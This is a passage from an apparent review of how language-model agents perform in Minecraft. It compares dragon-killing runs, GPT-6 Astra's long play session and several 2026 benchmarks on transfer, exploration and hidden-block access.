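The 605 deaths amount to one every 11 minutes for each player, so the agents were not playing safely, but some of the deaths were deliberate. At one point all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes because the dragon had got stuck and would reset once the End was empty. Human players also jump into the void as a shortcut home. An agent that dies loses what it is carrying but can return to its bed and try again, so persistence can make up for a lot of poor fighting.

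The agents could have looked up a guide during the run, because web search was one of their ordinary tools and wasn't turned off. However, none of their programs made a network request, and neither their chat nor the fifth agent's report mentions a web source, which suggests that they didn't.

Faldor and colleagues say the run is, to their knowledge, the first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents. The claim depends on several conditions, including that the agents used only the standard Mineflayer library, had no game-specific tools written by humans, and played in a world nobody had scouted. Two community projects had also reported killing the dragon. In one, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed it on Normal difficulty on 15 September 2026, using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other project used a fixed world chosen for speedrunning and Peaceful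 difficulty, which removes most monsters.

### GPT-6 Astra and KradleBench

In September 2026 the testing company Vals AI published the results of a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played for up to 141 hours through ordinary computer controls instead of writing Mineflayer programs. According to the Tom's Hardware article *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it got further than any other AI system in the test.

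GPT-6 Astra then lost most of what it had gained when a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed its bed and the chest holding its valuable late-game items. A player without a bed returns to the world's original starting point after dying. The model later spent several hours growing potatoes.

Potatoes are a reliable source of food, and a model can fall into a safe routine without any change of mood. The behaviour therefore doesn't establish the human-like loss of motivation that Tom's Hardware sees when it describes the model as apparently sad and defeated. More usefully, the episode shows that one explosion could undo many hours of work because the model kept its best equipment in one place. The Gemini team came close to a similar loss when the player carrying all twelve eyes drowned, but another player was eight blocks away.

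KradleBench, another test of language models in Minecraft, appeared in November 2026. Kradle runs a platform where developers build agents in Python and test them in Minecraft, and they can define their own worlds and objectives while the platform handles the infrastructure. It uses version 1.20.4 of the game, as Faldor and colleagues did. Researchers can use a shared platform like this to give several models the same world, controls and time limit. The dragon runs and the GPT-6 Astra test did not share these conditions.

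### Why the results don't compare directly

The table shows how much the conditions varied.

| Agent | Controls | Players | World | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Mineflayer programs, with some functions written by researchers | One | New worlds | Diamond tools in one of three runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Mineflayer programs, standard library only | Four | Random seed, Easy | Killed the dragon in 27 h 14 min |
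| Claude Opus 5 | 37 high-level tools | One | Normal difficulty | Killed the dragon |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary computer controls | One | Monsters present | Went furthest in the Vals AI test, then lost its equipment |

The controls probably matter most. With a program interface, the library handles aiming and timing, which an agent with a pixel interface has to get right by itself. The table doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is better at Minecraft than GPT-6 Astra, because the two models were doing different jobs. A disadvantage of programs is that, once running, they can respond only to dangers their author anticipated, which may help to explain why monsters caused most of the Gemini agents' deaths.

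Memory storage can affect an agent's performance as much as movement control does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an example from outside Minecraft, on a benchmark that tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it had selected. The same model scored 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost ($19,000 instead of $26,000), with software that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. A performance gap between two Minecraft agents could easily come from a similar difference in the surrounding software.

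The effect of team size is harder to assess. Four players can gather different materials at once and recover each other's belongings, but Claude Opus 5 needed no teammates, though it had more powerful tools. Adding players can also cause problems. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) put 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in a survival world for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point. They spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing scarce food under written rules, with permits and a ledger.

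Those 50 agents sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour, compared with about two for the Gemini agents. The goals and models differed, so the comparison can't show that 50 agents are too many. But in Y Combinator's experiment, a larger team used up shared resources faster and put much more effort into coordination.

Time limits are also hard to compare, because Minecraft keeps running while a language model generates a response. Each Gemini player had a program running only about 40 per cent of the time, so a faster model could have finished much sooner without making better decisions. Voyager avoided this problem by pausing the game while GPT-4 worked and counting rounds of prompting instead of hours. Elapsed time also doesn't account for the number of players. Four Gemini players over 27 hours add up to 109 player-hours, not far short of GPT-6 Astra's 141.

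Comparisons with people have the same problem. Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours for human players to finish the game, and a speedrun record of under seven minutes on a random seed. The first figure comes from players who may have been exploring or building along the way, and the second from experts trying to finish as fast as possible.

The Gemini result also comes from a single run. It was the first that Faldor and colleagues launched, so they did not choose the best of many attempts. But a system that wins only 5 per cent of the time could also win on its first attempt. One win proves that such agents can finish the game, but it gives very little evidence of how often they would.

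### Learning or recall

Researchers using the older testbeds rarely had to consider whether an agent had been trained on text about the game. DQN started with random weights, so it learned everything it could do in Breakout by playing Breakout. A language model's training data may include thousands of explanations of how to reach the End. If the model makes an iron pickaxe at the first attempt, it may have recalled the recipe from that data, in which case its success is not evidence that it can learn.

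Some of the Gemini agents' best moves look like recall, because human players have long used low ceilings against endermen and triangulation to find strongholds. The agents still needed skill to write code that worked in their particular world. They also had to learn some facts during the run, such as the location of the stronghold, the contents of their chests and the lake of lava that their bridge had to cross.

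A model's prior knowledge can be wrong, or it can go unused when it is needed. GPT-4 sometimes told Voyager to make a copper sword, an item that did not exist in the game at the time. Guides to the Ender Dragon routinely tell players to destroy the crystals first, and this advice very likely appeared many times in Gemini 4 Argon's training data. Yet the team fought the dragon for more than seven hours before one of the agents explained that the crystals were restoring its health.

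A good reply to the complaint that these agents merely remember is that reading can count as the earlier experience in transfer. An agent that learns from a wiki page how to make a portal, then builds one in the game, has carried knowledge from text into action. MineDojo was designed to make this possible, and people do the same when they look up a recipe before playing. Starting every agent without prior knowledge would make experiments cleaner but would exclude learning from text, one of the most useful abilities a learner can have.

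The reply justifies calling this transfer, but it covers only learning that happened before the game began. Lifelong learning also requires an agent to improve through its own experience and retain the improvement. The final result alone doesn't show how much a model learned while playing. A model with excellent recall could finish Minecraft while learning little beyond a few coordinates, and a fast learner could fail because its training data didn't cover blazes.

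Testing agents on unfamiliar rules would help to separate learning from recall. ARC Prize reports that in ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out the logic of environments it didn't know and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Some current models can therefore learn new rules quickly, at least in short tasks. Researchers could test this in Minecraft by changing the recipes or the behaviour of monsters without telling the agents, as the SAIL-ON evaluators did in the pogo stick task. An agent that relied on the wiki would keep trying recipes that no longer work.

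## Controlled tests of transfer and exploration in Minecraft

To measure how much an agent learns while it plays, researchers need to control what it carries from one task to the next and what its tools reveal about the world. Several benchmarks from 2026 control one or the other. An earlier benchmark, MCU, took the simpler approach of testing agents on as many different tasks as possible.

### MCU: thousands of separate tasks

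*MCU* first appeared in 2023 and was published in 2025. It contains 3,452 short tasks, such as mining stone, hunting a sheep or decorating a cave. Researchers can always make new and harder tasks by joining these with "and", "or" and "then", or by adding conditions such as using bare hands.

The language model GPT-4o sets up each task by choosing the landscape, weather, nearby creatures and starting inventory. An agent that has to mine diamonds, for example, gets an iron pickaxe and starts near diamond ore, so its score doesn't depend on the eleven steps that normally come first.

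A simple rule cannot measure how well a cave is decorated, so GPT-4o also grades videos of the agents. It looks at one frame in every 30 and gives scores from 0 to 1 for six qualities, including progress on the task, use of materials and creativity. To check these grades, 20 experienced players compared pairs of videos. Where the players had a clear favourite, GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 91.5 per cent over the six qualities, measured by F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. Agreement was 84 per cent for task progress but only 62 per cent for progress on crafting tasks, where random guessing would give about 50 per cent, so small differences in crafting scores are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

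GROOT, an agent that imitates a task shown in a video, attempted easy and hard versions of six tasks. Its average progress fell from 0.50 on the easy versions to 0.36 on the hard ones, but the effect varied by task. Progress fell from 0.85 to 0.50 for sleeping in a bed and did not fall for mining iron ore. In the easy version of the bed task, the bed was in front of the agent on an open plain. In the hard version, both were inside a house, where the agent sometimes opened a chest or walked out of the door instead of using the bed.

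The results also show how the agent does on other tasks after specialising in diamonds, which Baker and colleagues did not test in their work on VPT.

| Task progress in MCU | VPT before diamond training | VPT after diamond training |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, average of five tasks | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Mine diamond ore, tools supplied | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Make a crafting table from nothing | 0.30 | 0.90 |
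| Mine a diamond from nothing | 0.30 | 0.50 |

After training to obtain diamonds, the VPT agent was better at the sequence of tasks it had practised but worse at navigation and hunting. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, but VPT takes no instructions, so the agent couldn't be told to look for a village. It may still have been able to find one but looked for ore instead.

A large collection of tasks, such as the 3,452 in MCU, shows how much an agent can do at one moment but not how it learned to do it. An agent could score well on all of them because it practised them together, or because its training text described them. MCU provides only one row of the table of scores used to measure forgetting and transfer. Measuring learning over time requires at least two rows, taken at different points in training, and a comparison agent without the earlier training.

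### Carried-over items as a false sign of learning

Even two rows can mislead if the agent keeps its inventory. Suppose an agent makes a stone pickaxe and then has to make a stone shovel, starting from a log. The two tasks share seven of their eight stages, including making a wooden pickaxe. If the agent still has its old wooden pickaxe, it passes that stage before taking any action, and its score rises by 0.125 although it has learned nothing.

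Changes to the world can also make the next task easier, such as a crafting table left standing, a cleared path or a good position beside some trees.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, made this problem the basis of a benchmark, which they released in October 2026. They separate the state of the world from the state of the agent. The world state includes the inventory, the agent's position, the terrain and anything the agent has built. They describe the agent as

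$$A = (\pi, z, U), \qquad z_S = U(z_0, E_S)$$

Here $\pi$ chooses actions, $z$ is anything the agent can store internally, such as notes, programs or network weights, and $U$ is the rule for updating $z$. The agent first gains experience $E_S$ on a source task, and $U$ uses that experience to update the initial store $z_0$ to $z_S$. The evaluators then freeze $z_S$, reset the world and inventory, and start a fresh copy of the agent on a target task, carrying over only $z_S$.

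### Four kinds of earlier experience

Resetting the world removes carried-over items, but an experienced agent might still do better for reasons unrelated to what it practised. For example, any time spent in the game could fill its memory with useful facts about the controls. Song and colleagues therefore compare four conditions. In the stone-tool test, every agent must make a stone shovel.

| Condition | Experience before the stone shovel | Purpose |
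|---|---|---|
| None | – | Baseline |
| Related | The eight stages leading to a stone pickaxe | Does relevant experience help? |
| Unrelated | Collecting cactus, sugar cane, pumpkins, mushrooms and similar items | Does any experience help? |
| Shuffled | The pickaxe stages in reverse order | Does the order matter? |

The other two tests are shorter. In one, the agent goes from collecting birch logs and making birch planks to doing the same with acacia. In the other, it goes from a wooden axe to a wooden shovel.

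All three kinds of experience last the same number of steps: 900 in the wood-species test, 2,250 in the wooden-tool test and 3,600 in the stone-tool test. If an attempt ends early, the agent starts again until it has used up its steps. The amount of computing differs, however. In the stone-tool test, agents with related experience called their language model about 25 times on average, compared with 16 for agents with the other two kinds. If anything, the extra calls should have favoured related experience.

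The evaluators check each stage against the game's own data. The planks stage, for example, requires at least four planks in the inventory. The agent has at most 450 steps per stage, or 22.5 seconds at the game's normal speed, and the attempt ends at the first stage it fails. Three measures summarise the result:

$$\text{completion} = \frac{\text{stages passed}}{\text{stages planned}}, \qquad \text{graph progress} = \frac{\sum_e w_e q_e}{\sum_e w_e}, \qquad \text{milestones} = \frac{\text{items obtained}}{\text{items counted}}$$

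In the second formula, $e$ is a link in the dependency chain, such as "making planks uses up a log". Its weight is $w_e$, and $q_e$ is 1 if the agent passed the link's stage. The milestone measure counts only items from stages the agent reached. An agent that collects a log and then fails to make planks therefore scores 1/8 for completion but 1/2 for milestones.

### The stone-tool result

Song and colleagues tested one agent in this way, an extension of JARVIS-1. Its language model writes short instructions for a separate controller, STEVE-1, a 2023 network that turns a phrase such as "chop a tree" into keyboard and mouse actions. STEVE-1's weights never change, but after each source stage the language model stores a text record with a sentence of advice. When a new stage begins, the model receives up to four records whose instructions share words with the current instruction.

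Average completion in the stone-tool test was 0.150 with no experience, 0.050 with related experience, 0.025 with unrelated experience and 0.075 with shuffled experience. Two comparisons follow:

$$\text{related-source change} = 0.050 - 0.150 = -0.100$$

$$\text{adjusted contrast} = 0.050 - \frac{0.025 + 0.075}{2} = 0$$

The agent scored lower after related experience than after no experience. Its score after related experience was also no better than the average for the two control experiences, so nothing suggests that practising the relevant stages helped. The table gives completion for all three tests, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted contrast.

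| Test | None | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled | Adjusted contrast | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood species | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.050 | −0.723 to 0.823 |
| Wooden tools | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.000 | −0.152 to 0.152 |
| Stone tools | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.000 | −0.095 to 0.095 |

In both tool tests, agents with any kind of experience scored lower on average than agents with none. Their stored notes may have distracted the language model, but the evidence for harm is also weak. In the stone-tool test, the interval for the change of −0.100, calculated in the same way, runs from about −0.23 to 0.03, which includes zero.

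### What the null result can support

Each condition has only five runs, all in the same world, so the results provide only limited evidence. In the wood-species test, for example, removing a single run changes the contrast from 0.050 to −0.19. With this much variation, Song and colleagues would need about 80 runs per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true contrast of 0.2.

The stone-tool interval is much narrower because of a floor effect, so its narrowness isn't stronger evidence. The agents passed 12 of the 160 planned stages across the 20 target runs. No run got past making planks to make a stick or mine a stone, so the test provides no evidence about whether the agents could transfer what they knew about stone tools.

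The agents had similar trouble with the source tasks. In the wood-species test, the five agents with related experience passed only one source stage in total. An agent that has not managed to collect birch logs has little to transfer to the task of collecting acacia logs.

The shuffled condition also has a problem. In the stone-tool test, its first stage requires a stone pickaxe from an agent that has an empty inventory and 22.5 seconds. All 40 attempts timed out there, and because an attempt ends at the first failure, these agents never reached the other seven stages. The condition was meant to show whether order matters, but the agents only failed a practically impossible task eight times.

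A separate test of the controllers, without any earlier experience, shows where the difficulty lay. The table gives how many of the runs that reached each stage passed it, across 19 task chains.

| Stage | STEVE-1 | JARVIS-1, no planner | Optimus-1, no planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a log | 24 of 42 | 22 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Make planks | 14 of 21 | 11 of 20 | 16 of 23 |
| Make sticks | 2 of 13 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 14 |
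| Make a crafting table | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Adding a language model to plan made the results worse. JARVIS-1 with a GPT planner passed 1.5 per cent of stages over the twelve main chains, the same as an agent that did nothing. Doing nothing scores above zero because two of the chains begin with finding coal, which is already in view. The transfer experiment used this design with a memory added. A better memory can't help the agent much because its controller struggles to move items around the crafting grid.

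The null result is good evidence that a growing store of notes or skills doesn't prove learning, because an agent can fill its memory with advice about a task and be no better at that task afterwards. It provides almost no evidence about stronger agents, such as the Gemini 4 Argon agents, which had no trouble with crafting tables. Song and colleagues limit their conclusions to the agents and budgets they tested.

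Testing such agents in the same way would probably create the opposite problem, because an agent that always makes the stone shovel can't improve its completion score. Any benefit from experience could appear only in the time or number of actions it needs. The benefit of Voyager's library likewise appeared mainly in the number of rounds.

### MineEvolve's reported gains

*MineEvolve* (2026) reports that stored experience does help. Its agent also uses a language model to plan and STEVE-1 to act, and it learns in four steps:

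1. It records what each attempt at a subgoal changed, including the inventory, the type of failure and whether the agent got stuck.
2. It turns successes into skills, with conditions for using them, and repeated failures into remedies. If the agent keeps circling a block without collecting it, for example, the remedy is to clear the way or take another route.
3. It discards entries that are vague, impossible to carry out or in conflict with trusted ones.
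4. When the agent gets stuck again, it retrieves the relevant entries and rewrites only the unfinished part of the plan.

To measure the effect, *MineEvolve* froze the store after different numbers of episodes and then tested the agent on difficult held-out tasks involving iron, redstone, diamonds and armour. The table gives success rates in per cent, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind.

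| Episodes of experience | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineEvolve | 25.1 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Free-form written reflections | 25.1 | 27.3 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Static store | 25.1 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

This design has several good controls. Freezing the store rules out learning during the test, and episodes normally start with an empty inventory, which rules out most carried-over items. The column for zero episodes is the condition without experience. The other two rows show that how the agent stores its experience matters, since the gain was 9.9 points with MineEvolve and 4.5 with written reflections.

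The comparisons vary the amount of experience and how the agent stores it, but not its content. They therefore can't show whether the agent benefits from knowledge of iron tools or from general advice, such as how to avoid getting stuck, that any 400 episodes might have taught. Adding a condition in which the agent has experience of unrelated tasks would test this. A benefit from general advice would still be a gain from experience, but it would not show that one Minecraft skill builds on another.

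The two studies report very different results for STEVE-1. With a planner, the agents in *MineEvolve* complete about 98 per cent of wooden-tool tasks, while those of Song and colleagues mostly fail before making sticks. Different rules probably explain much of the gap, since MineEvolve's action space includes crafting and its agents also receive the game state as data. The two papers share a contact address and a code account, so their teams evidently overlap, but MC-EvoBench does not test MineEvolve. Testing it under the four conditions would be the obvious next experiment, because its agents get far enough that their scores would not all be near zero.

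### MineExplorer: hidden prerequisites

Prior knowledge of Minecraft makes transfer hard to measure. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun et al., 2026) argues that Minecraft benchmarks reward knowledge of game-specific rules, such as crafting recipes, that have little to do with exploring an unfamiliar place. A model trained on the game's wiki can therefore outscore a model that explores better but lacks that knowledge.

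They therefore removed such tasks. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 a summary of Minecraft's rules and had it judge which of 3,382 tasks from MCU could be solved with ordinary common sense. It kept 1,497. A group of language-model agents then combined these into chains of one to four linked tasks. The instructions leave out the earlier steps, so an agent told to mine a block may first have to work out that it needs a tool and find one. Human reviewers rejected faulty examples, leaving 813.

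The agent sees screen images, with up to 20 earlier frames as memory, and has three minutes of game time. Ju and colleagues tested 18 models, and the table shows the percentage of tasks that three of them completed.

| Linked tasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 32.7 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.2 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

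Compounding errors explain only part of the fall in success on longer chains. If Claude Opus 4.6's chance of completing each task had been 77.7 per cent, it would have completed 60 per cent of the two-task chains and 36 per cent of the four-task chains. Its actual scores are far lower, so having to discover the missing steps seems to add to the difficulty. Lack of time doesn't explain most failures, because the model needed an average of 107 of the 1,800 steps allowed when it completed a chain of two or more tasks.

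The most common error in Claude Opus 4.6's unsuccessful runs was failing to find or reach the target. The model completed 23.0 per cent of all tasks with one frame of memory and 41.1 per cent with 20, but only 37.6 per cent with 50, possibly because old images confused it.

One reason for caution is that Claude Opus 4.6 filtered the tasks, built the scenes and then came first. Human reviewers also judged the examples by watching the model's attempts. Ju and colleagues argue that fixed scoring rules and human checks limit any bias, which seems reasonable because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored nearly as well.

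The objection to game-specific knowledge is reasonable when the aim is to compare how well agents explore. But removing the recipes makes Minecraft less useful for testing lifelong learning, because the recipes create its long dependency chains. Prior knowledge still helps with the remaining tasks, because common sense also comes from training text.

### Mine Odyssey: real places without coordinates

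*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes crafting. It uses 30 real places that players have rebuilt in Minecraft, including Midtown Manhattan, Buckingham Palace and an ocean liner. Each of the 180 tasks lists 2 to 12 stops that the agent has to visit in order.

The agent receives the name of each stop but never its exact coordinates, and it can look for the stop's marker on a map. A marker also appears on screen when the agent is within 32 blocks of the stop. The developers turned off teleportation and automatic route-finding, so the agent has to find doors, stairs and ladders itself. It can write short programs to control its movements, and the game keeps running while it thinks. There are no monsters, and the lighting stays at noon.

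The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. Cao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 at four levels of reasoning effort, and its figures are for the highest.

| Model | All tasks | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6 | 87.2 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 63.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9 | 51.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7 | 28.0 | 23.6 |
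| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9 | 30.4 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.2 | 20.8 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 15.6 | 19.2 | 7.3 |

In more than half of the failed attempts, the agent didn't reach the first stop. Weaker models often stayed in one small area. Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 52 per cent of its turns this way, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It often reopened the map or studied screenshots without moving. In the White House, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found a passage blocked and spent 143 minutes going back and forth through nearby rooms. GPT-6 Astra entered through the same doorway, looked around, and reached the right bedroom by another route in under three minutes.

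Showing the agents where to go didn't fix this. When a green trail on the ground marked the route, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed slightly fewer tasks than without it, and GLM-5.3-Flash did not improve. Displaying the agent's position, a small local map, and markers visible at any distance raised their success rates by 6 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

These results show that the best current models can find their way around large unfamiliar buildings from screen images. Each task starts afresh, so the results don't show whether an agent would be faster on a second visit to the White House. The benchmark averages six tasks per place, so researchers could test this by letting an agent keep its notes from one task to the next.

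### EviCraft: tools that see through rock

Agents that play through Mineflayer, as Voyager and the Gemini 4 Argon team did, don't have to search for nearby ore because their tools can find it behind solid rock. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this access matters.

Their software lets the same agent play under two sets of rules. In the restricted version, the agent and its tools have information only about blocks and creatures that have been in the agent's line of sight or that it has touched, and they lose the information about a block after it has been out of sight for 20 seconds. In the open version, they have information about everything in the surrounding area, as with Mineflayer. Even the restricted agent sees better than a human player, since it sees in all directions, sees equally well in the dark and always identifies blocks correctly.

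Six models each played 50 one-hour games under each set of rules. The goal was to get as far as possible towards opening the portal to the End, and opening it was worth 300 points.

| Model | Restricted | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 |
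| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 |

Access to hidden blocks raised scores more than using a better model did. The three Flash models scored higher under open rules than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model, did under restricted ones. The Flash models found diamonds in 76 to 94 per cent of open games but in 32 to 40 per cent of restricted ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached diamonds in 72 per cent of its restricted games, but then usually failed to get obsidian and never entered the Nether.

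Yi and colleagues traced the difference to searching. They split the game into eleven stages and gave DeepSeek v4.1 Flash whatever it needed to start each one. In five stages with nothing hidden to find, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts under restricted rules and 149 under open rules. In five other stages, it had to find iron, diamonds, obsidian, a Nether fortress or the End portal, and it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts under restricted rules and 125 under open rules. Removing only the line-of-sight rule closed 93 per cent of the gap in its overall score.

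Hiding blocks from the model but not from its tools made little difference. When only the tools could detect blocks through rock, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash recovered 70 per cent of the gap and GLM 5.3 Flash 98 per cent. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls to a tunnelling tool, the tool returned the target's position before breaking any blocks.

The restricted task is hard but possible. Thirty human operators given the same information and commands found the diamond in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. Doubling the full game to two hours raised the share of games in which the model found a diamond from 32 to 46 per cent. It still failed in more than half of them, so it needs better ways of searching as well as more time.

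Yi and colleagues didn't test Gemini 4 Argon, so how much it gains from hidden information is unknown. But access to that information would distort a test of transfer. An agent whose tools give it the ore's location doesn't need to learn where to dig, so the test couldn't show whether it carries that skill into a new world.
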